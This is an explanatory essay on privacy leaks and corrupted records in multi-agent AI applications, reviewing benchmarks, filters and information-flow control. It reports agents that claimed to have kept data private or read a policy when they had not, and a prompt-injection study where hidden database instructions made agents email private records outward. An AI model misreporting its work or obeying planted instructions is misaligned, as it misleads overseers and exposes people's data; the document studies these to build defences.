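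AgentLeak's formula evaluates each channel separately, so it can miss information that is revealed only by combining channels. For example, the clinic's calendar might show a four-hour infusion every third week and a message to the billing agent might mention an anti-nausea drug, which together suggest that the patient is having chemotherapy.

Ogundoyin and Ikram searched 179,098 cases, including pairs of channels and pairs of agents, for reconstructions of this kind. An automatic judge flagged 550 candidates, but they inspected and rejected all of them. They also cite work by Patil and colleagues in which an adversary reconstructed hidden attributes by combining harmless answers from several agents. Both findings can hold because ordinary traffic seldom contains the pieces an adversary would collect. Many of the values in AgentLeak's vaults, such as social security numbers, also cannot be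 deduced from context, so the absence of reconstructions is weaker evidence of safety for information that can be, such as a diagnosis. A definition of a leak that covered reconstruction would have to consider everything a recipient has received and what can be deduced from it, which a list of allowed fields cannot do.

When an agent holds data that only a later agent needs, whether this counts as a leak depends on how permission is defined. Suppose the clinic runs its agents in a chain, from intake to scheduling to billing, and the billing agent needs the insurance number. The scheduling agent's copy is not a leak if there is one allowed set for the patient's whole request, since the request requires the number, but it is a leak if permission depends on the recipient, as Ogundoyin and Ikram propose, because the scheduling agent has no use for it.

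The disagreement is about whether "the task" means the whole job or one agent's part of it. The narrower reading is better when the billing agent could look up the number itself. If it can get the number only through the chain of agents, passing the number along is part of the scheduling agent's work, and the clinic should say so in its rules. An agent shouldn't pass along a field just because a later agent might find it useful, since that is true of every field in the record.

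An agent can leak data that it needs for a task by disclosing it to the wrong user. For example, a patient wants an earlier appointment, and the scheduling agent looks for someone willing to swap. The agent needs the names, phone numbers and preferred times of both patients. But if it tells the first patient the name of the person who holds the earlier slot, that is a leak, because the first patient has no right to that information. A list of permitted fields that includes "name" and "phone number" does not prevent this, because it does not specify whose name and number the agent may share.

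Gupta and colleagues therefore label every fact twice, once for whether the task should use it and once for which users may see it. In their terms, the scheduling agent has committed a visibility violation but not an appropriateness violation. The second label brings the definition closer to Nissenbaum's parameters, which already included the recipient and the person the information is about. It also leaves more room for disagreement. Human annotators who checked the labels agreed with 86.5% of the task labels and 80.6% of the visibility labels.

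## How often agents leak data and what reduces it

In AgentLeak's main experiment, agents passed on data outside the allowed set in about two thirds of runs. In most of those runs, the final answer contained none of that data. Agents leaked data about as often without an attacker as with one, which suggests that the leaks come from the applications' ordinary design and from what the models write.

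### Why agents pass on too much

The clinic's leak begins before any agent sends a message, when the database tool returns all 29 fields instead of the few the job needs. Developers often give agents broad access on purpose so that they can search for what they need. In a June 2026 report, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues name such access as one reason leaks occur in routine work. The report describes a joint test by the AI Safety Institutes of Singapore and Korea, which evaluate AI systems for their governments. The surest fix is a tool that returns only the needed fields, because the agents then never receive the diagnosis and can't pass it on.

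The handoff then passes on whatever the first agent has collected. El Yagoubi and colleagues examined several frameworks, which are toolkits for building agents. In CrewAI, messages between agents carry the full context of the task. MetaGPT shows each role's messages to every agent, and in AutoGPT any step can read anything in memory. None of the three filtered internal messages by default. These defaults are convenient because an agent that receives everything rarely has to ask for more.

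Each added agent is another possible recipient of leaked data. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran 485 of AgentLeak's scenarios with two to ten agents. The overall leak rate stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, but disclosure to the added agents rose from 0% to 52.2%. The 0% is true by definition, because the two-agent version has no added agents. The experiment gave the added agents no permissions, but the data still reached them through routine coordination.

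Free text makes the spread hard to stop. In the clinic's database, a diagnosis is stored in the "diagnosis" column of one patient's row. Once an agent writes it into a sentence, the sentence has no label attached to show whose diagnosis it is or who may read it. Software can't easily restore that label, because a model's output may draw on anything in its context. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) concludes that, for now, one has to assume that the output carries the labels of every input. Losing track of whose data it is matters even more when several users share one application, which is the setting PiSAs tests.

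Models also misjudge what a recipient should get. *The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested four models in 222 scenarios, with the same records and privacy policy but different descriptions of the recipient. In plain text, forbidden data appeared in 83.3% of replies to a human user and in 94.8% of replies to an AI agent. Both rates are high because the scenarios pressed for the data. In a test without that pressure, the rate was 12%.

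The recipient's technical role may matter more than whether it is a machine. In a follow-up, GPT-4o disclosed an average of 4.2 fields to an ordinary user, 4.8 to a human engineer and 5.0 to an AI agent, and the difference between the engineer and the agent could easily be due to chance. A controlled test on Llama 3.3 70B found no reliable effect. El Yagoubi and colleagues suspect that training is responsible, since models learn caution from conversations with people and see little traffic between agents, but this is still a hypothesis. If they are right, a model's discretion is poor protection when one agent hands data to another.

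### AgentLeak's results

El Yagoubi and colleagues ran AgentLeak's 1,000 scenarios between October 2025 and January 2026 on five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. All five date from 2024, so they were already old when tested. The researchers ran each scenario twice on each model, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator that delegated work to one other agent. After excluding 21 attempts that timed out or left incomplete records, they had 4,979 pairs of runs. A run counts as leaking if it exposes at least one forbidden field.

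| Channel | Single agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | None exist | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | None exists | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

The two-agent version leaked less of the user's data in its final answers. Dividing the work may explain this, but El Yagoubi and colleagues caution that the coordinator also received a more structured description of the task, which alone may have made its answers shorter. They did not test this by giving the single agent the same structure.

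Messages between agents leaked data more often than final answers did with every model. The rate ranged from 28.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2% for Mistral Large. GPT-4o had the widest gap, with forbidden data in 17.2% of its final answers and in the internal messages of 76.8% of its runs. Among domains, healthcare had the highest leak rate for messages between agents, at 87.1%. Shared memory did not increase the number of runs that leaked, because every run that leaked through memory also leaked through a message or the final answer.

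Checking only the final answer missed about 60% of the leaking runs in the paper. About 3,430 of the 4,979 runs leaked somewhere, and in 2,076 of those an internal channel leaked while the final answer was clean. The paper's abstract states that such checks "miss 41.7% of violations", but that percentage is a share of all runs, including the ones that leaked nothing.

The paper also overstates how much attacks increase leaks. Messages between agents leaked in 68.8% of cases in the main experiment, but in only 28% to 35% of cases in a smaller, attack-free sample on four frameworks. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacks in the main experiment. But messages leaked in 69.3% of cases in that experiment's attack-free runs, compared with 70.6% with a weak adversary and 66.3% with a strong one, so attacks can't explain the difference.

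The software that ran the agents is a more likely explanation. A later experiment in the same paper used CrewAI and LangChain, included attacks in two thirds of its scenarios, and still started from an internal leak rate of only 31.5%. Ogundoyin and Ikram also found that the choice of framework alone changed leak rates by a factor of about 150. For an application built on a common framework, an internal leak rate of a third may therefore be a better guess than two thirds, at least with models of that generation.

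Besides leaking forbidden data in internal messages, agents put it into the arguments of tool calls in 62% to 86% of cases, in a sample of 100 scenarios per model. Log files contained it even more often. For the clinic, a leak through a tool call could be worse than one in the handoff, because the tool may belong to another company.

An LLM judge made most of the decisions about what counted as a leak. El Yagoubi and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the pipeline missed 7.4% of leaks in validation, but it also wrongly flagged 4.8% of clean passages. An expert reviewed 100 detected leaks and confirmed 94.

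### The Singapore–Korea tests

AgentLeak's figures are of little use for judging the models that a developer would choose in late 2026. The two safety institutes' tests are more current, although they covered only single agents and the institutes did not name the models. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports the first round, from January. Each institute ran 11 attack-free scenarios ten times on three models, making 660 runs in total. The models met every safety criterion in 57%, 36% and 14% of Singapore's runs, and in 35%, 14% and 3% of Korea's. The weakest model often did not get far enough to leak anything, and in Korea's runs 82% of the safety criteria for it could not apply.

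The June round had 12 scenarios, six from each institute, again with ten runs per model in each institute's own test environment. Tasks included onboarding new employees, handling refunds, booking flights and writing public help pages from internal support records. The table below combines the two sets of scenarios, which Baek and colleagues report separately.

| Model in June | Fully safe, Singapore's runs | Fully safe, Korea's runs | Fully safe and correct, Singapore's runs | Fully safe and correct, Korea's runs |
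|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 49% | 19% | 18% |
| B | 81% | 77% | 48% | 33% |
| C | 46% | 43% | 21% | 23% |

The best model in June did much better than the best in January, but the tasks had changed and the letters stand for different models, so the comparison doesn't measure progress. A run could also fall short of fully safe without leaking data. One "safety" criterion required a meeting invitation to go to five named people and no one else, so an agent that forgot one of the five would fail it without disclosing anything.

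Agents often completed a task correctly but broke safety rules along the way. In one scenario, a pushy customer asked about a delayed laptop and demanded the supplier's name and prices, which the agent had to keep confidential. In every one of Singapore's runs, Models A and C handled the inquiry correctly but broke at least one safety rule, while Model B broke none. Agents generally recognised passwords and access keys as sensitive. They had more trouble when whether information was sensitive depended on the audience. For example, they left customers' details in when they turned support tickets into a public page.

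The institutes also found agents whose actions contradicted what they wrote. An agent handling a refund noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk flags. It then listed those flags in its message to the customer and afterwards recorded that it had not revealed them. In January, an agent failed to open the company's data-sharing policy, claimed to have read it, and invented a policy to follow. In June, another agent reported that a flight payment had gone through when the browser still showed the payment page, and entered two "confirmed" flights in a calendar, which is a corrupted record rather than a leak.

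These examples do not show how common the mismatches are. Human reviewers read a tenth of the runs and then searched others for the odd behaviours they had noticed, but they did not publish an overall rate. The examples do cast doubt on the simple safeguard of asking an agent whether it kept the data private. The refund agent's report would have passed that check even though its message to the customer exposed private data.

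The judge was more reliable in June than in January. In June, it agreed with human reviewers on 99.3% of the sampled criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. In January, it disagreed with them on 18% of safety decisions. One frequent error in January was treating an agent's mere access to sensitive data as a violation.

### Loose Lips

*Loose Lips* (Sharma et al., October 2026) studied conversations between two agents acting for different people, and counted the private facts leaked rather than the runs with a leak. The ten invented users had an average of 147 facts each on file, covering matters such as finances, health and housing. One agent pursued a task for its user, such as negotiating with a landlord, and the other played the landlord. Combining users and tasks gave 4,410 conversations for each pairing of models. GPT-5 had labelled which facts were appropriate to share in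 each task.

The seven models that started the conversations leaked between about 1% and 4% of the facts they should have withheld. These rates can't be compared directly with AgentLeak's higher ones, which measure the share of conversations with any leak. At a 4% rate, a conversation with 100 private facts would leak four of them, and AgentLeak would count that conversation as a leak. The models were also far from the current best. All came from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and they shared only about a quarter to two fifths of the facts their tasks required.

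Sharma and colleagues conclude that capability and leakage are "fundamentally coupled", because models that shared more of the necessary facts also tended to leak more. Their figures support a tendency, but leakage varied between models that shared similar amounts. Llama 3.1 70B shared 33.6% of the necessary facts and leaked 1.5% of the private ones, while the reasoning version of Qwen3 8B shared slightly less, 33.0%, and leaked more, 2.2%. A developer may be able to increase useful sharing and reduce leaks with better models and instructions.

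Longer conversations gave mixed results too. Leakage by the reasoning version of Qwen3 4B roughly tripled between one turn and six, from 1.6% to 4.9%. It rose by about 40% for Llama 3.1 8B and stayed level for the reasoning version of Qwen3 8B. (One table in the paper prints these rates ten times as large, but the averages elsewhere fit the smaller numbers.) Most models leaked fastest in the first one or two turns, so cutting conversations short would not prevent much of the leakage.

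None of these tests depends on an intruder, but attacks use the same paths. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in a database that led an orchestrator's agents to email private records to an outsider despite access controls.

### Prompts and filters

The easiest remedy is to tell agents to protect private data. El Yagoubi and colleagues compared this instruction with other defences, including role separation, which gives agents distinct responsibilities, and LlamaGuard and PromptGuard, two ready-made classifiers from Meta. They tested the defences on scenarios that involved no attack but were chosen to provoke disclosure.

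| Defence | Leaks in final answers | Leaks in internal channels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 31% |
| Privacy prompt | 19% | 29% |
| Role separation | 22% | 28% |
| PromptGuard | 8% | 29% |
| LlamaGuard | 6% | 30% |
| Output filter | 1% | 31% |

The output filter nearly eliminated leaks in final answers but didn't reduce leaks in internal messages, because it didn't check those messages. It could even do harm if a developer took the clean answers as proof that the whole application was safe. The agents that wrote the internal messages did receive the privacy prompt, but it reduced internal leaks by only two percentage points.

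Sharma and colleagues had more success with a prompt that asked both agents to consider the sender, the recipient and the task before including any personal information. They report that it cut leakage by about 61% on average with almost no loss in task performance. But in six-turn conversations, leakage fell by only 43% for the reasoning version of Qwen3 4B and 16% for the reasoning version of Qwen3 8B, and it rose slightly for Llama 3.1 8B.

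The wording of a prompt can also increase leakage. Another of their prompts stressed that the task must succeed and that agents must share every necessary piece of information, "without sharing any unnecessary or private information". Leakage rose by 39% despite that last clause. Developers who urge their agents to be thorough can probably expect more leakage too.

A stricter message format may reduce leaks. In *The Interlocutor Effect*, 94.8% of plain-text replies to AI agents leaked data, compared with 83.1% of replies in JSON, a format that divides data into named fields. The benefit varied widely between models, and El Yagoubi and colleagues saw some models fill in a field simply because it was there. The clinic could use that tendency by giving the scheduling handoff only three fields.

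A filter can also inspect the internal channels. For AgentLeak, El Yagoubi and colleagues built one that masked forbidden fields in messages between agents and in writes to shared memory. In a test on 120 scenarios, it reduced internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%. Most of the additional failures were in tasks that required agents to share data legitimately. In 50 other scenarios, strict settings stopped agents from sharing any sensitive data, and the agents completed only 35% to 65% of tasks.

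A clinic may accept losing about five tasks in a hundred if a person picks up the failed bookings. The 2.4% is harder to reproduce, because the filter had the scenario's list of sensitive fields and its allowed set, and a real application rarely comes with either. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a later guard that its developers also tested on AgentLeak, has the same requirement. The paper describes that test as enforcing "a fully specified per-task privacy contract".

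Ogundoyin and Ikram's filter, RECONS, also takes the recipient into account. It looks for protected values in a message, checks whether the recipient may have them, and masks or encrypts any that are forbidden. A blanket filter masks every sensitive value it finds, so it would hide the patient's phone number even from the agent that has to call them.

| Filter | Forbidden values still disclosed | Permitted values preserved |
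|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | All |
| Blanket masking | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

The two filters block about the same share of forbidden disclosures, but RECONS lets most legitimate ones through. In 95.5% of its remaining failures, RECONS did not recognise the protected value, so the failures had little to do with permissions. Protected values are often hard to recognise when agents paraphrase. In a breakdown of 226 leaks found by AgentLeak, 184 were paraphrases or similar rewordings, which a search for exact values or familiar number formats would miss.

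### Information-flow control

Filters look for sensitive content after an agent has written it. Information-flow control instead labels data at its source, carries the labels along as the data moves, and blocks any flow that the labels forbid. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies the method to a command shell for agents, describes labels that list permitted readers. If a message $z$ draws on two pieces of data, $x$ and $y$, only those who may read both may read the message:

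$$R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y)$$

$R(z)$ is the set of permitted readers of $z$. The software sends $z$ to a group of recipients $T$ only if every recipient is a permitted reader ($T \subseteq R(z)$). For example, if the clinic lets the intake, scheduling and billing agents read phone numbers but only intake and billing read insurance numbers, a message containing both may go to billing but not to scheduling. The rule doesn't require judging how sensitive the text looks.

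Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, built a system called FlowSeal that applies this idea to personal assistants with access to email and documents. It works in roughly four steps:

1. When a tool fetches a record, FlowSeal labels it with its owner according to where it came from. The agent doesn't decide what is sensitive.
2. FlowSeal keeps track of the labelled data as the agent works.
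3. Before any tool call that writes or shares something, a program outside the model checks the destination. The agent can't skip this check by misunderstanding its task.
4. If protected data might be about to leave, a separate model compares the protected records with the proposed text and judges whether the text reveals them. It does not see the conversation, so nobody in the conversation can talk it round.

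In tests that included deliberate attempts to extract data, 0% to 3.3% of protected items leaked. The assistant scored 72.4% for usefulness in ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. Shim and colleagues did not test accidental leaks between agents of one application. Their design could probably extend to the clinic, though, because in toolkits such as OpenAI's the model hands off work to another agent by calling a tool, and FlowSeal runs its check when the model calls a tool.

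Step two is difficult because a model may use anything in its context, so a cautious system has to assume that it used everything. *SPA* (2026) explains that FIDES, an earlier system for agents, combines the labels of all the information the agent has seen into one label for the whole context and checks each tool call against that label. Under that rule, once the clinic's intake agent has read the full record, everything it writes carries the restrictions of the psychiatric notes, so it may no longer send even a phone number to the scheduling agent.

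Security researchers call this label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates agent systems of different shapes and sizes to test how much better design could limit it. The number of agents and how tools were divided among them made a large difference, but no design entirely prevented the loss of usefulness. The simulator tracked labels without running real tasks, so it doesn't show how many bookings a clinic would lose.

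One way around the problem is to keep restricted data out of the main agent's context. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a pattern, used in FIDES, in which a second, isolated model reads such data so that the planning model's label stays permissive. The clinic could do something similar with an ordinary program that copies the three fields from the record into the handoff. The intake agent would request the transfer without reading the diagnoses.

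The other way is to allow exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that declassification permits specified releases of data that the labels would otherwise block. For example, the clinic might let the intake agent release appointment times derived from a restricted record. A person or model then has to decide whether a particular text contains only those times. FlowSeal uses an LLM to make that decision in its fourth step, so it still depends on a model's judgement when releasing data, even though its other checks follow fixed rules.

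Information-flow control also depends on the labeling rules being right. If the clinic marks the whole record as readable by the scheduling agent, the agent will receive all 29 fields. A field's label also doesn't reflect what someone has typed into it, so a remark about dialysis among the patient's preferred times would still reach the scheduling agent.

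## What counts as a corrupted record

Labels and filters control who can read a patient's phone number, but they don't ensure that the number is right. To judge that, a tester has to know what a correct record looks like, and organisations seldom write this down in full.

Two tests cover most cases. A record is corrupted if, because of what agents did, either of these holds:

1. It breaks a rule that the organisation has stated, such as "no doctor sees two patients at once".
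2. The stored data at the end matches no run in which the agents did their jobs one after another, starting from true information.

### The two tests

The first test is consistency in the database sense. Suppose the clinic stores each phone number in both the calendar and the accounts and requires the two copies to agree. One agent takes a patient's new mobile number from a web form and enters it in both places, while another does the same with a landline number from a call. Either agent alone would keep the copies equal, but if their writes interleave, the calendar can end up with the landline and the accounts with the mobile. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) describes the same pattern with two variables that must stay equal.

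This test can only use rules that someone has stated. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rules vary from task to task, and that those for outside systems are often implicit and checked late. Programmers can use the general rule that code must compile and pass its tests, but a clinic has no rule that general.

The second test is based on serializability. Lyu and colleagues require a concurrent run of agents to match some run in which the agents act one at a time, both in what each agent sees and in the final state. Only the final state matters for corruption, since an agent can see an outdated value without using it and still leave every record correct.

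Lyu and colleagues apply this to agents that work side by side and exclude an agent's own helpers. At the clinic, the intake agent is still busy when the billing agent starts, so the two could never run one after the other. The units to put in order are instead whole jobs, such as one patient's request with everything the agents do for it, or one payment from an insurer. Mraz and colleagues object that serializability does not fit long-running, nested agent work at all, but they are objecting to it as a guarantee for running agents. The objection has less force against using serializability to judge the records afterwards, as long as the tester picks sensible units.

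The second test has to compare the result with runs in which the agents do their jobs properly, because an agent that misreads its instructions and charges the wrong patient would do so regardless of the order in which the agents run. Lyu and colleagues similarly assume that an agent working alone from a suitable starting state achieves its aim.

Some failures leave a record that passes both tests. If the intake agent tells a patient that the appointment is on Thursday and the calendar correctly has Tuesday, the answer is wrong but the record is correct. The mistake becomes a corrupted record only if an agent stores it. The record is also correct if a patient cancels an appointment and regrets it an hour later. But if the patient only asked whether cancelling was free and the agent cancelled the appointment, the record is corrupted, because no proper run of that job removes the booking.

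### A lost update in numbers

The billing agent caused a lost update when it overwrote the insurer's payment. Suppose the same thing happens to another patient, who owes $500. Agent A posts a $120 insurance payment, and agent B adds a $50 fee.

| Step | Action | Stored balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads the balance | 500 |
| 2 | B reads the balance | 500 |
| 3 | A writes 500 − 120 | 380 |
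| 4 | B writes 500 + 50 | 550 |

Either serial order would have left 430, so the final 550 fails the second test. The patient owes $120 too much. If steps 3 and 4 happen in the opposite order, the account ends at 380 and the clinic loses its fee instead.

A balance of 550 breaks no obvious rule, and both agents did their arithmetic correctly. The first test would catch the error only if the clinic also kept a list of charges and payments and required the balance to equal their total.

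*Systematic definition and classification of data anomalies in DBMS (English Version)* (2021) describes a lost update as a pattern in which one transaction reads a value, a second replaces it with a new version, and the first then overwrites that version with another. Here, transaction B reads 500, A replaces it with 380, and B then overwrites 380 with 550.

We can also see the problem without computing any balances. Berenson and colleagues define two actions as conflicting if different transactions perform them on the same item and at least one of them is a write. Whichever transaction acted first in a conflict must also come first in any equivalent serial order. B read the balance before A wrote it, so B must come before A. But A wrote the balance before B did, so A must also come before B, and no serial order satisfies both requirements.

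This method is stricter than the second test and can raise a false alarm. For example, two agents might each read that a referral letter is missing and then each mark it as received. Their reads and writes interleave just as A's and B's did, but the record ends as "received", as it would if one agent had finished before the other started, whichever went first.

### Other kinds of corruption

Every example in the next table fails the second test. For each one, the last column gives a rule that would let the first test detect it too.

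| Kind | Example at the clinic | Rule that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Half-finished work | The calendar accepts a booking, and the application crashes before it charges the fee | Every booking has a fee |
| Duplicate after a retry | The accounts software adds a fee but its confirmation gets lost, so the billing agent charges again | One fee per appointment |
| Stale write | An agent reads that a doctor works on Friday, someone moves the session to Monday, and the agent books Friday | Every booking falls within a session |
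| Effects in the wrong order | An agent sends an old phone number and then a correction, but the correction arrives first and the old number replaces it | None that is obvious |
| Work built on a cancelled step | The billing agent charges for a booking that the application then cancels, and the fee stays | Every fee belongs to a current booking |
| False value or wrong patient | The billing agent charges the right fee to the wrong John Smith | None, if he has an appointment too |

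Cleaning up after crashes and retries is harder with agents than with ordinary programs. Mraz and colleagues describe an agent that crashes after weighing several options. Nothing outside its context records what it had decided, so its replacement must start again or work out how far the first agent got from whatever changes it finds. A second run may also make different choices and repeat actions the first run had already taken. If the first run booked a meeting for Tuesday at ten and the second booked it for Thursday at two, a search for identical entries would miss the duplicate.

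Mraz and colleagues illustrate two other kinds of corrupted record with a programming job in which several agents remove an obsolete setting from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Two of the agents write to the same test file, and one version silently overwrites the other. The tests still pass because they run with the wrong setup. One of those two agents also relies on an attribute that a third agent has already deleted. The agent that needed the attribute started after the deletion, as planned, but the plan didn't account for this dependency.

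When Mraz and colleagues ran this job, agents working strictly one at a time made no errors. Agents working in parallel, with only the planned order of tasks enforced, finished about 40% sooner but broke such dependencies. The models were the same in both settings, which suggests that the timing of the work caused the errors, but the comparison covered only one job, with five runs per setting.

### Khan's four anomalies

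Khan defines four anomalies precisely enough for a program to look for them in a trace. In Khan's model, an agent's operation reads some stored values, generates text, and then writes. Operation $i$ reads at time $r_i$ and writes at time $w_i$, where time is the number of operations logged so far. A cell is any stored value that agents share.

A history contains a **stale-generation** anomaly if there are operations $i$ and $j$ by different agents, and a cell $c$ that $i$ read and $j$ wrote, such that

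$$r_i < w_j < w_i \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{read}_i(c) \neq \mathrm{write}_j(c)$$

In other words, another writer changed the value while the agent was still generating. In the balance example, B read 500 at time 0, A wrote 380 at time 1, and B wrote at time 2. Since $0 < 1 < 2$ and $500 \neq 380$, the definition applies. If B had waited for A to finish, it would have read at time 1, and $r_B < w_A$ would be false.

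The other three definitions are:

- **Causal-cascade:** an operation $j$ still stands although it depended, directly or through other operations, on the writes of an operation $p$ that the application has since cancelled. Formally, $p \in \mathrm{preds}_j$, $p$ is aborted and $j$ is not, where $\mathrm{preds}_j$ is the set of operations whose results $j$ had observed.
- **Tool-effect reordering:** an operation issues at least two writes in the order $io$, and the same writes take effect in a different order $co$. Formally, $|io| \geq 2$, $co$ is a permutation of $io$, and $co \neq io$.
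- **Phantom-tool:** an agent plans to use a tool $t$ that is available when it reads but gone when it writes. If $G_r$ and $G_w$ are the sets of tools available at those two times, then $t \in G_r$ and $t \notin G_w$.

Causal-cascade comes closest to being corruption in itself. A fee for a cancelled booking is wrong whatever else happens. The older database equivalent is the dirty read, in which a transaction uses a value that another transaction later withdraws. Berenson et al. say that such a value "never really existed". But $\mathrm{preds}_j$ lists what an operation observed, which may be more than it used. If an agent happened to see the booking while correcting the patient's address, the new address is still right after the cancellation.

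Stale-generation is corruption only when the outdated value affects what the agent writes, as it did with the balance. The definition also excludes some lost updates. Khan had four agents add their next steps to one shared plan at the same time in Letta, a platform that gives agents lasting memory. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared because the last agent to save overwrote the others' additions. Khan does not count these losses as stale-generation, since Letta puts the current plan into each agent's context before every generation step.

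Reordering is harmless if the order doesn't matter, but it can be serious if it does. Khan gave models five tools for setting up a database, which had to be run in order, starting with creating the database and ending with opening it to live traffic. GPT-4o-mini issued several calls in a single turn in all 30 trials. The standard tool runner in LangGraph, a common agent framework, starts all the calls in a turn at the same time, and in 22 trials they took effect out of order. In some of these, live traffic went to a database that did not exist yet. Claude Haiku 4.5 made one call per turn, and its calls never took effect out of order.

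The tools were stand-ins with artificial delays, so 22 in 30 is not an estimate for real software. More worryingly, the conversation log always listed the results in the intended order, so a developer who read it would have concluded that everything had gone to plan.

A phantom tool creates a risk of corruption but isn't itself corruption, because a call to a missing tool normally fails and changes nothing. The risk comes from steps the agents have already completed. If the clinic's payment tool disappears after the scheduling agent has booked the slot, the job may stop with the slot booked and no payment taken.

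### Two correct agents and a faulty image

Lyu and colleagues measured a case in which both agents followed their instructions and the result was still wrong. It took place on Kubernetes, software that runs applications on a group of machines. Each service has a deployment, a record that specifies, among other things, which image (packaged version of the program) to run.

A faulty update had put the wrong image on the geo, profile and reservation services of a hotel booking application. Agent A had to find and repair every affected deployment. Agent B had to prepare a canary for geo, which is a test deployment that copies the service's current image and later receives a small share of live traffic.

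1. A lists the deployments and finds three to repair.
2. At 4.5 seconds, B reads geo's image, which is still the faulty one.
3. At 6.1 seconds, B creates the canary with that image. The canary is not running yet.
4. At 8.2 seconds, A restores the correct image on the three services from its list.
5. Both agents report success.

The canary still has the faulty image. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had gone first, A would have found the canary in its scan and repaired four deployments. Either order would have left the canary correct, so the actual result fails the second test. No alarm goes off, because the canary is idle until the next release, when it starts receiving real users.

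The problem arose even though A and B wrote to separate records, which is a common precaution. A changed only existing deployments, and B only created a new one. But B's canary depended on an image that A was about to change, and A's repair list depended on a set of deployments that B was about to add to. Separation alone could have prevented this only by stopping each agent from reading anything the other might change, and then neither could have done its job.

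The same thing can happen with the clinic's calendar. One agent sees that nobody has an appointment on Friday and closes Friday's session. Meanwhile, another sees that the session is open and books a patient into it. The first writes to the list of sessions and the second to the list of appointments, and the patient arrives to find the clinic closed. Database researchers call this write skew.

Khan's stale-generation definition does not apply to B in the Kubernetes case, because geo's image had not changed yet when B created the canary. It applies to A only if the list of deployments counts as a cell. A detector that tracked each deployment separately would not flag a conflict for A, because the canary did not exist when A looked.

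Lyu and colleagues write that "no stronger model would act differently", since every step was correct when the agent took it, but this is probably a little too strong. A's closing check listed the new canary, and A decided it was outside the incident. A more suspicious agent might have looked at the canary's image. Still, an application that relies on such suspicion is unprotected when the second agent acts just after the first one's final check.

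### Stale reads that change nothing

An agent that reads an outdated value may still write what it would have written with the current one. Khan measured how often this happens by giving an agent the same context twice, once with each value, and comparing its decisions.

In a controlled task where the agent had to give a support ticket one of three priorities, the decision changed in 150 of 200 cases (75%). Khan also took stale reads from earlier trial runs, with very different results for different roles:

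| Role | Cases in which the decision changed |
|---|---|
| Reviewer assessing a document | 43 of 43 |
| Engineer resolving a ticket | 18 of 33 (54.5%) |
| Editor writing a definition | 0 of 100 |

The reviewer needed the document to judge it, whereas the editor wrote much the same definition whatever the file contained. The two worked together in one set of runs, and every run met the definition of stale-generation. But only 43 of their 143 stale reads (30%) affected a decision. A language model judged the free-text answers, and a human who checked 60 of them agreed with it on 59. In all these runs, the agent had read a cell before anyone filled it, so only the controlled task tested a true value that had gone out of date.

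A count of stale reads is therefore an upper limit on the corruption they cause, and the actual amount may be far lower. At the clinic, the billing agent would be like the reviewer because it computes the new balance from the old one, while a scheduling agent that happens to see the balance would be more like the editor.

The comparison is harder still because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a changed decision may be partly due to chance. Khan's definitions treat an agent's output as fixed by its input, and Khan concedes that an agent with the current value might have written the same thing. The definitions can show that a value changed at the wrong moment, but not that the change affected what the agent wrote.

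The second test has a similar problem. If a patient asks for any morning next week, an agent working alone could correctly book any of five days. A tester who compares the calendar with one reference run will wrongly flag the other four. The tester has to accept every state that a correct one-at-a-time run could produce, and nobody can list all of them for an open-ended task.

Lyu and colleagues dealt with this by handwriting conditions for ten pairs of tasks, so that a run passed if it was equivalent to doing the two tasks one after the other, in either order. The canary, for example, had to end up fully configured and with the correct image. Agents that ran simultaneously without coordination met the conditions in only 13% of trials. The researchers chose pairs that would collide, so agents should do much better on ordinary workloads.

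Such conditions leave the agent free to choose, but they detect only what their author anticipated. So in practice, the second test often becomes the first, with rules written for one task.

### False values that pass every check

Suppose the clinic's intake agent passes on an outdated notice that a doctor's Thursday sessions have moved to another building. The scheduling agent enters the wrong address in the appointment, and another agent copies it into the letter to the patient. Each write is complete, in the right order and based on the latest stored value, and the records agree with each other. A database can provide all four transaction guarantees and still store the wrong address.

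The second test covers this case because it requires true information, but to apply it, someone has to know where the doctor really is. A trace may not help because, as Khan notes, a value an agent has made up can look the same there as the result of a stale read.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, studied how such errors spread before they reach a final result. They track one false claim at a time. An agent adopts the claim if its output states it or depends on it, so repeating the claim in order to reject it does not count. If $s_i(t)$ is the probability that agent $i$ has adopted the claim by round $t$, then the claim's coverage among $n$ agents is

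$$S(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(t)$$

The agents have reached a false consensus when $S(t)$ stays above a chosen threshold for several rounds.

Their model of the spread assumes that each colleague who has adopted the claim has an independent chance $\beta$ of passing it on in a round. An agent that hears from $k$ such colleagues therefore adopts the claim with probability $1 - (1-\beta)^k$. In a test where every agent could read every other agent's messages, the best-fitting $\beta$ was 0.37. At that value, an agent would adopt the claim 37% of the time after hearing it from one colleague and 75% of the time after hearing it from three, although all three may be repeating the same mistake. The test used a meaningless codeword, so these numbers reflect how readily agents repeat a claim more than how readily they believe it.

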